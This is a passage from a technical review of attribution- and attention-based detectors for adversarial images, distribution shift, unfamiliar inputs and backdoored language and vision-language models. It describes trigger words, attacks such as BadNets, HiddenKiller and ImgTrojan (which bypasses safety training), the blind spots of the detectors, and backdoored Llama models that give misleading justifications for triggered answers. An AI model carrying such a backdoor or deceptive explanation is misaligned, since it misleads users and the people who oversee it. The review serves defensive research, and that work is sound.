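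All five networks need adversarial images for training. When the training set included every attack in the test, X-Ensemble had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The image alone was enough to detect some attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network without attributions scored 1.00 against FGSM. It scored only 0.83 against DeepFool, while the network given guided backpropagation attributions scored 0.99. Attributions therefore helped most against attacks that make smaller changes to the image. The full ensemble was rarely better than the best single network, but a defender cannot know in advance which network that will be.

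The choice of training attacks matters more than the number of attribution methods. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for attacks that did not appear in training. DDN is another attack that limits the total change, and OnePixel altered three pixels in this experiment.

| Attack in the test | Trained on FGSM and DeepFool | Trained on FGSM only | Trained on DeepFool only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
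| CW | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| DDN | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| OnePixel | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

A detector trained on one kind of attack was no better than guessing against the other kind, and sometimes worse. The detector trained on DeepFool had an AUROC of 0.39 on PGD images, which means it usually scored them as cleaner than clean images. Training on one example of each kind fixed this for CW, DDN and PGD, but helped less with OnePixel. X-Ensemble also did worse when attackers prepared the images on a different network. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.8 for DeepFool, CW and DDN, even though it had trained on examples of these attacks. Wang and colleagues report no detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, so it isn't clear how many images X-Ensemble would catch in use.

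To repair the images it flags, X-Ensemble adds random noise to about half of the pixels with the highest attributions, then classifies the result with a version of the network trained on such images. Against the CW attack on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 0% to 74%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 86% to 82%.

ExAD and X-Ensemble both use several methods, largely because an informed attacker may find it harder to fool all of them at once. Neither measures how much the methods disagree.

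### How much methods disagree on ordinary inputs

Data scientists see such disagreement often. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 who work with explanation methods, and 21 had run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Almost all of them considered the raw scores of different methods incomparable, so they compared which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common:

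$$\frac{|T_k(a) \cap T_k(b)|}{k},$$

where $T_k(a)$ is the set of $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $a$, ignoring signs.

A detector that flags inputs on which explanation methods disagree can flag a clean input and accept a triggered one, as it would in the four-feature model. For the clean input (1, 1, 1, 0), the plain gradient is (1, 2, 1, 8), so its top two features are the fourth and the second. Gradient times input gives (1, 2, 1, 0), which ranks the second feature first, with the first and third tied for second. The two methods share one of their top two features, so their agreement is 0.5. On the triggered input, both methods give (1, 2, 1, 8), so their agreement is 1.

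Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on real data and found that the normal level of agreement varied widely across datasets and pairs of methods. On criminal records with seven features per person, gradient times input agreed well with integrated gradients, but both disagreed strongly with the plain gradient. Disagreement was generally stronger on loan applications with 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words.

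For photographs, agreement between explanation methods depended on whether the features were whole regions or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a sample of feature combinations, had a rank correlation of 0.90 on regions. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 on pixels. A detector could hardly measure a drop in agreement between the second pair, because their explanations are almost uncorrelated even on normal images.

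Some of this variation comes from the measures. Any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so their feature agreement can't fall below 0.6, and random lists would average 0.71. Random lists of 11 words from a 44-word article, roughly the average length in the news data, would average only 0.25. An agreement of 0.6 is therefore the lowest possible with seven features but well above chance for an article of that length.

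Calculation errors can add to the disagreement. Methods such as KernelSHAP use random samples, so two runs of the same method can give different rankings. Sarpong and Commey recommend measuring each method's error against a longer, more accurate run before treating a disagreement as real, even when the two methods share their baseline and other settings. A detector could in principle skip this step if anomalous inputs changed the total disagreement, but large sampling errors would hide a small change.

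The normal level of disagreement also depends on the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats this level as something a developer can set during training, so two models for the same task can differ in how far their explanations conflict. The theorem in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that, if the true relationship in the data involves an interaction between features, a gap between the attributions of different types of model cannot be fully explained by limited data or randomness in training. A defender who checks a neural network's explanations against those of a simpler model should therefore expect some conflict even when both models are accurate and untampered with.

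### Stability also depends on the method

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five groups, including pneumonia, tuberculosis and normal, first adjusting only the final part of each network and later adjusting deeper layers too. They compared the saliency maps from the two stages on 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both times.

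The overlap between two maps is the area that both highlight divided by the total area that either highlights. A result of 1 means that the highlighted area did not change. The comparison used two relatives of Grad-CAM. LayerCAM weights each position in the network's grids separately, while Grad-CAM++ gives each grid one weight.

| Network | Accuracy after training | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ |
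|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 97.3% | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 93.6% | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 97.3% | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM but DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal, although ResNet50V2 ranks last under both methods. The effect of the method also differed between diagnoses. For InceptionV3, switching from LayerCAM to Grad-CAM++ lowered the overlap from 0.720 to 0.404 on COVID-19 images, but only from 0.767 to 0.725 on images with lung opacity.

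The overlap depends partly on how much of the image a method highlights. Two unrelated maps that each cover 80% of an image would have an overlap of about 0.67, while maps that each cover 20% would have about 0.11. The experiment measured change between two stages of training, and it shows that ordinary training can move the highlighted area a great deal while the diagnosis stays correct. A detector calibrated on one version of a model could therefore raise false alarms after a routine update. The experiment doesn't show how the maps respond to noise or to an attack.

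A detector based on disagreement would need a separate normal range for each model and pair of methods, and probably for each class. An anomaly might raise or lower the disagreement, so each range needs an upper and a lower limit. To flag 1% of normal inputs, a defender could set each limit so that 0.5% of trusted inputs, or one in 200, fall beyond it. With ten classes, the defender would need 2,000 trusted images to have even one beyond each limit in every class, whereas SentiNet needs about 100 in total.

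## Detecting distribution shift from changes in attributions

A change in the data can spread across thousands of inputs without making any one of them look odd. For example, a bank that trains a loan model on applicants from one region and then expands into another may never receive a strange application, even though the usual mix of incomes and debts has changed. The bank has to wait years to learn who repays, so it can't check right away whether the model has become less accurate. It could compare new applications with old ones, but that would also flag changes in features the model ignores. Comparing the model's predictions avoids this problem, but it can miss changes in two features whose effects cancel out. Comparing attributions is meant to avoid both problems.

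### Telling old attributions from new ones

Mougan, Kasneci and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation Shift*, gave this comparison its name. A longer paper, *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023), turned it into a detector for tabular data:

1. The defender trains the model on old data and sets some of the old data aside.
2. They compute Shapley values for the data set aside and for the new inputs, which need no correct labels.
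3. They mark each list of scores "old" or "new" and train a second classifier, usually logistic regression, on half of the lists to tell the two groups apart.
4. They measure the classifier's AUROC on the other half. A value above 0.5 suggests that the attributions have changed.

Statisticians call steps 3 and 4 a classifier two-sample test. The old data must not include the model's training data, because overfitting alone could make attributions on that data look different.

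The test doesn't assume that a shift makes attributions larger or smaller, or more or less varied. But logistic regression can miss some of these changes because it relies on a weighted sum of the scores. If the scores spread out evenly around the same average, for example, its AUROC stays at 0.5. Logistic regression is still useful because its coefficients show which features' attributions changed.

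An AUROC slightly above 0.5 can also be due to chance. With 100 old and 100 new inputs in the test half, the standard error is about 0.04, so 0.55 is weak evidence of a shift. With 10,000 of each, it is about 0.004, so even a trivial shift can be statistically significant.

### When the target is a product

Suppose two features each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is their product. In the old data the features are independent. In the new data their correlation is 0.2, but each feature's own distribution is unchanged.

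For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, knowing one feature says nothing about the average output, because the other averages zero. Therefore $v(\{1\}) = v(\{2\}) = 0$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = x_1 x_2$, and the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\, x_1 x_2.$$

When the features are independent, half of the products are positive and the average Shapley value is 0. With a correlation of 0.2, about 56% are positive and the average is 0.1.

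Mougan and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that sums the outputs of many small decision trees, on such a product with a little noise added. They drew 50,000 old and 50,000 new inputs and used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare them. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and its p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed.

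| Quantity compared | p-value |
|---|---|
| First feature | 0.33 |
| Second feature | 0.60 |
| Shapley value of the first feature | 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁵³ |
| Shapley value of the second feature | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The tests on Shapley values detect the shift, which the tests on single features miss. The p-values are so small partly because the samples are large.

However, the example doesn't show that a defender needs explanations. Each Shapley value here is half the prediction, so a test on the predictions would work just as well. Checking the correlation directly would also find the change, although a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features to check.

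Attributions have a clearer advantage when another feature hides the change. If the target is $x_1 x_2 + x_3$, ordinary variation in $x_3$ makes the change in the predictions harder to see. Shapley values score $x_3$ separately, so the change in the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ stays visible.

For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average in the old data. Testing each attribution is the same as testing each input, except that features with zero weight are ignored. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which a linear model's Shapley values do reveal a changed correlation, but only because they recompute the averages for missing features from the new data.

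### A detected shift is not a loss of accuracy

The table compares four changes, assuming the model has learned the original relation exactly. The second and third come from experiments by Mougan and colleagues.

| Change in the new data | Tests on single inputs | Test on predictions | Tests on Shapley values | Does accuracy fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two features of a product become correlated | miss it | detects it | detect it | no |
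| A feature the model ignores moves up by 1 | detect it | no change | no change | no |
| The two features of a sum swap ranges | detect it | misses it | detect it | no |
| The target changes from $x_1 x_2$ to $-x_1 x_2$ | miss it | misses it | miss it | yes |

In the third case, the model adds two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and the new data swaps their ranges. The sums keep the same distribution. The first feature's Shapley values used to lie between −0.5 and 0.5 and now lie between 0.5 and 1.5, so a classifier can use them to separate old data from new with an AUROC of 1, even though every prediction is still right.

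Conversely, in the fourth case the inputs have not changed, but every prediction now has the wrong sign. This is called concept shift. In the bank's case, it could be a recession in which people with the same incomes and debts as before stop repaying. The formula for a Shapley value uses the model, the input and the reference data that fills in missing features, but not the correct label. If only the labels change, the attributions can't change, and the AUROC stays at 0.5 no matter how many errors the model makes.

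An example in the 2022 paper seems to contradict this. Mougan and colleagues changed the relation between inputs and target, and the Shapley values changed too. But they had trained a second model on the new labels and compared its attributions with those of the first. A bank with new labels could measure the old model's accuracy directly. In 2022 they also presented explanation shift as a better indicator of changes in predictive performance, but they dropped that claim in 2023 and wrote that the method can detect neither concept shift nor a decline in performance.

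### Results on tabular data

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, a doctoral thesis by Mougan Navarro (2025), has the fullest set of comparisons. One experiment uses the target $x_1 x_2 + x_3$ and gradually raises the correlation between the first two features. Another trains a model to predict income from US census records that exclude one ethnic group, then applies it to new data with a growing share of people from that group. The table gives the correlation between each detector's score and the size of the shift, so 1 is best.

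| Detector | Changed correlation | New group, logistic regression model | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on each input | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Change in the ranking of features by importance | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Classifier on Shapley values | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

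A plain test on each input detects the new group as well as Shapley values do, but it fails completely on the changed correlation. Measuring the distance between old and new predictions works nearly as well as using Shapley values in all three columns and takes much less computation.

The classifier trained on inputs probably did badly at detecting the changed correlation because it was a logistic regression, which cannot use the product of two features. A more flexible classifier might have found the shift without explanations.

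These correlations also give little information about how often each detector raises an alarm when nothing has changed, which a defender would need to know. A score that rose steadily from 0.500 to 0.501 would have a correlation of 1 with the size of the shift but be useless in practice.

The AUROC depends on both the prediction model and the detector. When half of the new census records came from a group missing from the training data, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.625 across combinations of seven prediction models and several detectors. Some of that variation is intended, because the method is supposed to measure how a shift affects a particular model. But even for the same boosted trees, the AUROC ranged from 0.546 to 0.606 when only the detector changed.

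Mougan Navarro also trained models on 2014 census data from California and applied them to other states in 2018. For a model that predicts whether someone has a job, the detector's AUROC was below 0.60 in most states but clearly higher in Puerto Rico. The detector's coefficients pointed to citizenship and military service. This helps in deciding what to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model makes more errors in Puerto Rico.

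The diagnosis can also be fragile. For a model that predicts whether a commute takes more than 20 minutes, the 2023 paper found the largest shift in Puerto Rico, while the thesis found it in Kansas.

A test on a whole batch is also poorly suited to rare anomalies, such as occasional inputs with a backdoor trigger. If 1% of new inputs are anomalous and the classifier separates all of them from the old inputs, but the other 99% look like old data, the AUROC is only 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505. Distinguishing this from 0.5 would take roughly 27,000 old and 27,000 new inputs in the test half. Rare anomalies call for a detector that tests each input separately.

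### Gradients on unfamiliar images

*GAIA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) is such a detector for out-of-distribution images, meaning images of things outside a model's classes, such as a plant given to a model that classifies only animals. It uses the gradients behind Grad-CAM, which measure how the class score responds to each cell of the network's internal grids. It needs no training, trusted set or out-of-distribution examples.

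For familiar images, many of these gradients are exactly zero. Chen and colleagues found far fewer zeros for unfamiliar ones, especially in the deeper layers. The first version, GAIA-Z, computes the share of non-zero gradients in each grid $k$ and combines the shares:

$$e_k = \frac{1}{Z}\,\Big|\Big\{(i,j) : \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \neq 0\Big\}\Big|, \qquad \text{score} = \sqrt{\sum_k e_k^2}.$$

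Suppose there are two grids of four cells each. A familiar image might have one non-zero gradient in the first grid and none in the second, which gives a score of $\sqrt{0.25^2 + 0^2} = 0.25$. An unfamiliar image with three non-zero gradients in the first grid and four in the second scores $\sqrt{0.75^2 + 1^2} = 1.25$.

Unfamiliar images have fewer zero attributions, so their explanations are spread out, unlike the concentrated saliency map that a patch trigger tends to produce. Chen and colleagues prove that a feature whose gradient is always zero must have zero attribution, but this doesn't explain the experimental finding that unfamiliar images have fewer zeros.

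The second version, GAIA-A, uses the average gradient in each grid, which tends to have more extreme values for unfamiliar images. It considers all classes instead of only the predicted one. It also divides by the square root of the average gradient at the network's last feature layer. This average moves in the opposite direction for unfamiliar images, so the division widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images.

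The table gives the share of unfamiliar images detected at a false positive rate of 5%, averaged over four or five collections. ASH and ReAct, the best competing methods, trim the network's internal activations before measuring its confidence.

| Familiar data and network | GAIA-Z | GAIA-A | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 96.7% | 87.3% | 73.6% (ASH) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 70.9% | 31.0% | 25.5% (ReAct) |
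| ImageNet, BiT-S | 47.1% | 62.6% | 67.8% (ASH) |

GAIA-Z has by far the best results on the small CIFAR images, but ASH beats both versions of GAIA on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues point out that ASH needs careful tuning and GAIA needs none.

The averages combine very different results from different collections. On a second CIFAR-100 network, GAIA-Z detected 84.8% of photographs of house numbers but only 12.9% of images from TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects and animals. GAIA also performs worse on vision transformers, according to Chen and colleagues.

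### When the network has seen more of the world

*GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) retested GAIA on publicly available networks, some trained only on the familiar data and others trained first on a much larger image collection. The table compares GAIA's average AUROC with that of the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images.

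| Familiar data and training | GAIA-A | GAIA-Z | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet, from scratch | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ImageNet, pretrained | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

GAIA-Z had the best average of any detector on the CIFAR-100 network trained from scratch, although it caught only 48.7% of unfamiliar images at a 5% false positive rate. On the pretrained ImageNet network, GAIA-A did slightly worse than guessing. The Mahalanobis detector failed on the CIFAR-100 network instead.

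Seleznova and colleagues suggest that broad pretraining gives a network useful features even for unfamiliar images, which suppresses the irregular behaviour that GAIA detects. Pretraining also makes familiar images easier to group, which helps distance-based detectors. The two kinds of network also differ in architecture, so pretraining may not be the whole explanation.

Their own method, GradPCA, also uses gradients, but with respect to the network's weights instead of its input or internal grids, so it doesn't compute attributions. It averages the gradients for each class of training images, then measures how much of a new image's gradient it can reproduce by combining those averages. A low share means the image is unfamiliar. GradPCA scored 0.94 on the pretrained CIFAR-100 network and 0.82 on the pretrained ImageNet one. Unlike GAIA, it needs labelled training data. The influence-based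 detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* also compares inputs with known examples. It beat the standard methods on CIFAR images very unlike the training data, but only in its offline version.

The usual test collections may also make the problem look easier than it is. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that ImageNet labels an electric ray. They tested 21 detectors, not including GAIA, on eight image classifiers. Variants of the Mahalanobis detector caught the most images on six of the eight, but even the best pairing of detector and classifier caught only 35.6% at a 5% false positive rate. For one of the classifiers, the best result was 83.1% on NINCO, an earlier collection, but 35.0% on the new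 images.

Models that match images with text did somewhat better when Rozumnyi and colleagues gave them a list, written by a language model, of similar things outside the 1,000 classes. The best model caught 48.7%. When the list included the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the best model caught 94%, but a defender would not normally have those names in advance.

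## Backdoored language models: token attributions, attention and self-written explanations

An attacker can insert a rare word, such as "cf", into otherwise normal sentences, where it works much like the sticker on a stop sign. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention heads then move information between tokens. For each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens that token can draw on, and takes more information from those with larger weights. In a classifier such as BERT, every token can draw on the whole text, while in a model that writes text, each token can draw only on itself and earlier ones.

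*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) shows that a one-word trigger changes where attention heads concentrate. In one example, a head that had focused on "brilliant" in a film review moved to "entirely" when that word was the trigger. Heads that had focused on separators or on neutral words such as "acting" also moved to the trigger, as did the attribution scores. As with a small patch on an image, the explanation of a triggered input is more concentrated than that of a normal input. It is probably also more stable when the surrounding words change.

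### A score for every token

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, built a detector on this pattern for models that classify text. Their method, X-GRAAD, computes two numbers for each token $k$ in a text of $n$ tokens:

$$A_k = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \bar a_{jk}, \qquad G_k = \Big\lVert \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial e_k} \Big\rVert_2.$$

Here $\bar a_{jk}$ is the share of attention that token $j$ gives to token $k$, averaged over all heads and layers, so $A_k$ is the total attention that token $k$ receives. $G_k$ is the size of the plain gradient, where $\ell$ is the raw score of the predicted class and $e_k$ is the token's embedding. X-GRAAD compares both numbers with their averages over the text, multiplies the results, and takes the highest token score as the score of the whole text:

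$$s_k = (A_k - \bar A)\cdot\frac{G_k}{\bar G}, \qquad \psi = \max_k s_k.$$

The attention weights from each token sum to 1, so the average $\bar A$ is always 1. The table shows the calculation for a clean sentence and a triggered one, using invented numbers.

| Sentence | Token | $A_k$ | $G_k$ | $s_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a superb film | a | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.3 × 0.5 = −0.15 |
| | superb | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 |
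| | film | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 × 1 = 0 |
| a superb film tq | a | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.10 |
| | superb | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 × 0.4 = −0.16 |
| | film | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.10 |
| | tq | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 × 3.2 = 4.48 |

The clean sentence scores 0.45 and the triggered one 4.48. For most models, Das and colleagues set the threshold at the score that 5% of clean validation texts exceed. When a text's score is above the threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the most suspicious token, for example changing "tq" to "tqx", and classifies the text again. The defender needs the model's gradients and attention weights and a set of clean texts, but no example of a trigger.

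The formula gives a negative score to any token that receives less attention than average, however large its gradient, so it would miss a trigger that works without attracting attention. The highest possible score for a text of $n$ tokens is $n(n-1)$, or 20 for five tokens and 380 for twenty, so a threshold set on long reviews could also miss a trigger in a short one.

Das and colleagues tested three attacks. BadNets adds rare words to training texts, RIPPLES also adjusts the model's weights to strengthen the backdoor, and LWS learns which words to substitute. The table gives the range of attack success rates with X-GRAAD in place.

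| Model | Sentences from film reviews | Full film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DistilBERT | 0–2.7% | 0.2–9.0% | 0–0.3% |
| ALBERT | 0.2–20.1% | 0.1–6.0% | 0–0.4% |
| RoBERTa | 0–1.8% | 0.5–1.5% | 0.7–26.9% |
| DeBERTa | 10.8–22.4% | 8.6–26.2% | 2.1–48.5% |

For comparison, fine-tuning the BERT models on clean data left attack success above 80%. X-GRAAD is much less effective on DeBERTa. Against BadNets on news topics, 48.5% of attacks still succeeded with X-GRAAD, compared with 3.9% with ONION, which uses no attributions and instead deletes words to which a separate language model assigns low probability.

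The zeros for BERT are surprising. The attacker's target label for film reviews was "negative", and BERT's accuracy on clean review sentences was about 92%. One would expect such a model to label a few positive reviews negative even if the defence removed every trigger. Das and colleagues don't explain why this never happened.

Das and colleagues also don't report detection or false positive rates. Clean accuracy usually fell little, but false alarms could still have been common, because misspelling one word seldom changes the label of a clean review. The threshold for ALBERT flags about 35% of clean texts. They justify it as roughly one standard deviation above the mean, but that level would flag only 16% if the scores followed a bell curve. Against LWS on review sentences, ALBERT's clean accuracy was 81.5% with X-GRAAD and 92.4% with ONION, which also stopped more of the attacks.

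When a trigger is a phrase, a backdoored model can learn to respond mainly to its most distinctive word. Das and colleagues planted the phrases "the silver quill", "a crimson echo" and "james bond" in separate BERT models. X-GRAAD cut attack success from 100% to 1.2%, from 100% to 5.8% and from 83% to 2.2%, respectively. In the examples they show, most of the score fell on "quill", "crimson" and "bond".

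X-GRAAD also worked when the attacker kept the correct labels on the poisoned training texts, which makes poisoning harder to notice. It cut attack success from 100% to 1.2%. However, the trigger in that test was again the rare word "cf", and the whole evaluation assumes short, rare triggers.

### When no single word stands out

An attacker can avoid rare words by using a sentence structure as the trigger. The HiddenKiller attack, for example, rewrites texts to open with a subordinate clause, so "a dull film" might become "when you watch it, the film is dull". Every word is ordinary, and other sentences with the same structure can activate the backdoor even if they share none of these words.

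*TCAP* uses a bound to explain why attention may not concentrate on such a trigger. The paper studies images, but the argument also applies to text. If a head gives all its attention to $m$ trigger tokens, the entropy of its attention (a measure of how widely it spreads) is at most $\log m$. For a one-word trigger, the entropy is 0. If the relevant structure involves 15 words of a 20-word sentence, the entropy can reach 2.7, close to the 3.0 for attention spread evenly over the whole sentence.

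Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, measure how similar the heads' attention patterns are instead of how concentrated each one is. For a model that writes text, they record how much attention each generated token gives to each prompt token. They put each head's weights into one list and compare pairs of heads by cosine similarity, which *DetectViT* also uses and which is 1 for identical patterns. The table gives the similarity that only 1% of head pairs exceeded in three backdoored versions of Llama 2, a text-writing model.

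| Trigger | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word (BadNets) | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Sentence structure (HiddenKiller) | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| Several triggers together (CBA) | 0.930 | 0.995 |

The signal is excess agreement, as it was for patches in *DetectViT*. Agreement failed to reveal a faint pattern spread over a whole image, but here it rises even for a trigger that involves the whole sentence. Jin and colleagues suggest that the trigger is such an easy cue that several heads attend to the same tokens and ignore other features of the text. However, the table describes only the most similar pairs. With the HiddenKiller trigger, 99% of pairs had a similarity below 0.972.

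Similarity alone could also implicate harmless heads, so the method combines it with a measure of importance. Let $c_h$ be head $h$'s highest similarity to any other head, and $g_h$ its gradient-based importance as a share of the most important head's. Its safety score is

$$S_h = 1 - \big[0.7\,c_h + 0.3\,g_h\big].$$

The rule labels a head suspicious if its score is below 0.3 and safe if its score is above 0.7. A head with similarity 0.99 and importance 0.2 scores 0.25, so it is suspicious. A head with similarity 0.90 and the same importance scores 0.31, which is between the thresholds, but it would be suspicious if its importance were 0.3. The rule can therefore flag a head for being important as well as for being unusually similar to another head.

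Attention heads that process triggers may also process normal inputs. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied models with backdoors that switch the output language. It compared the heads most important for processing the trigger with those most important for encoding the output language in normal use. Between 18% and 43% of the heads in the two groups combined belonged to both. Disabling every trigger head in such a model would probably damage its normal use of language.

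PURE, an earlier method, removes heads whose attention a trigger word seems to have captured. Jin and colleagues instead retrain suspicious heads. They move each suspicious head's attention towards the average of the safe heads, then fine-tune the model on a few clean examples, changing the suspicious heads only slowly. Once the model is in use, an input with abnormal similarity would start this process. The table gives attack success for sentiment classification with BERT.

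| Trigger | Before repair | After PURE | After aligning heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.7% | 17.0% | 11.2% |
| Synonyms | 90.2% | 20.2% | 15.5% |
| Exclamatory sentence | 95.4% | 28.2% | 20.4% |
| Sentence structure | 94.2% | 35.3% | 15.7% |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT | 91.3% | 29.5% | 21.7% |

Sentence-structure triggers were about twice as hard for PURE to handle as rare-word triggers. Aligning heads narrowed that gap, but it worked least well when the only trigger was the style of ChatGPT's rewriting. In the rare-word test, the repaired model mislabelled about 9% of clean reviews, so an attack success rate of 11.2% is probably not far above its normal error rate. On Llama 2, the rare word was no longer the easiest trigger to handle, since 25.6% of rare-word attacks still succeeded, compared with 20.2% of sentence-structure attacks.

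These results measure how well the method repairs a model. Jin and colleagues don't say how high the similarity must be to flag an input, or how many triggered and clean inputs would exceed that level. A defender could use their method to clean a model but would have to work out the input-level detector's error rates for themselves.

How well aligning heads works depends on the attacker's goal as well as the trigger. In Llama 2, it reduced the success of a backdoor activated by the words "Discussing OpenAI" from 97.4% to 14.5% when the backdoor made the model refuse requests. When the same words changed the sentiment of the response, success fell from 86.3% to 24.6%, while another method, GraCeFul, reduced it to 11.0%. Jin and colleagues think this is because a change of tone affects word choice throughout the response without causing a concentrated disturbance in attention. Influence-based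 detectors, which compare how an output and trusted examples depend on the model's weights, don't require a particular change in attention.

### Judging a model by its attention to clean images

Models that combine images with text give a defender another place to look. *EntropyScan* tests a whole model without using a triggered input. Its premise is that planting the backdoor also disturbs how the model distributes attention over clean images. The detector compares the suspect model with the official version from the original developer:

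1. It gives both models the same 200 clean photographs. In the first layer of the language model, it records how much attention the latest token gives to each part of the image, and rescales these weights so that they add up to 1.
2. It computes a form of Tsallis entropy, $H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the share on part $i$. It averages the result over heads and generated tokens to get one number per photograph.
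3. It expresses each number as a distance from the official model's typical value, ignoring whether it is higher or lower.
4. It flags the suspect if these distances separate it from the official model with an AUROC of at least 0.8.

With four image parts, evenly spread attention of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) has an entropy of 0.75, and concentrated attention of (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.06. Either value could be suspicious if the official model's typical value were 0.4. EntropyScan therefore doesn't depend on whether a backdoor concentrates or spreads attention.

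In a test on 96 backdoored and 96 clean models, EntropyScan detected about 97% of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones. It detected every model attacked with ImgTrojan, which uses chosen images to bypass safety training, and every model attacked with VL-Trojan, which combines triggers in image and text. It detected fewer of the models attacked with ShadowCast, which alters images almost imperceptibly: 87.5% of those trained to misidentify objects and 93.8% of those trained to write misleading descriptions. Checking a model takes about four seconds.

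Weak backdoors are harder to detect. The AUROC was 1.00 when ShadowCast succeeded about 95% of the time, but fell to 0.77 when attackers had poisoned so little of the data that the backdoor worked only 16% of the time. This weakness is tolerable if the aim is to catch reliable backdoors, but a backdoor that rarely works could still be dangerous.

The absence of false positives may not extend to other kinds of clean models. Every clean model in the test had the same training settings as a backdoored one and differed only in having clean data. This isolates the effect of the poison well, but a company might download a model that someone has honestly retrained on medical scans, which could also change its attention to ordinary photographs. A detector that measures distance from the official model would have no obvious way to distinguish such retraining from a backdoor. Even for models like those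 in the test, zero errors in 96 is compatible with a false positive rate of about 3%.

It is also uncertain how far the premise extends to text. Lyu compared clean text classifiers with ones that had a sentence-structure backdoor and found no easily visible difference in how much attention went to punctuation and special tokens. This doesn't conflict with the EntropyScan finding, which is based on a different measure and a different kind of model. Together, the two findings suggest that a backdoor doesn't necessarily change every measure of attention.

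### When the model explains its own answer

Language models can also explain their answers in words. Ge, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Backdoors Speak*, planted backdoors in Llama models and asked them to justify their answers. In the main experiments, the word "random" at the end of a film review made the model call the review positive. Ge and colleagues then had the model complete the sentence "The sentiment of the above movie review is positive because", or the same sentence with "negative" in place of "positive".

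For one triggered review that complained about stale jokes, the model wrote that the review was positive because "random" is "a fun word!" For another, which called a film "god awful", it wrote that words like "random" suggested enjoyment. Other explanations did not mention the trigger. In one of these, the model wrote that a disappointed review was positive because its tone was polite and helpful.

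To measure consistency, Ge and colleagues generated five explanations for each of 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs, with enough randomness for the wording to vary. They compared all ten pairs of explanations for each input using Jaccard similarity and semantic similarity. Jaccard similarity is the number of elements, such as words, that two texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. Semantic similarity compares the meanings of two texts using embeddings from another model.

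The paper gives conflicting accounts of the result. The 2024 abstract and parts of the main text describe the explanations of triggered inputs as more consistent than those of clean inputs, but the abstract of the conference version (Ge, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls those of triggered inputs "diverse and logically flawed".

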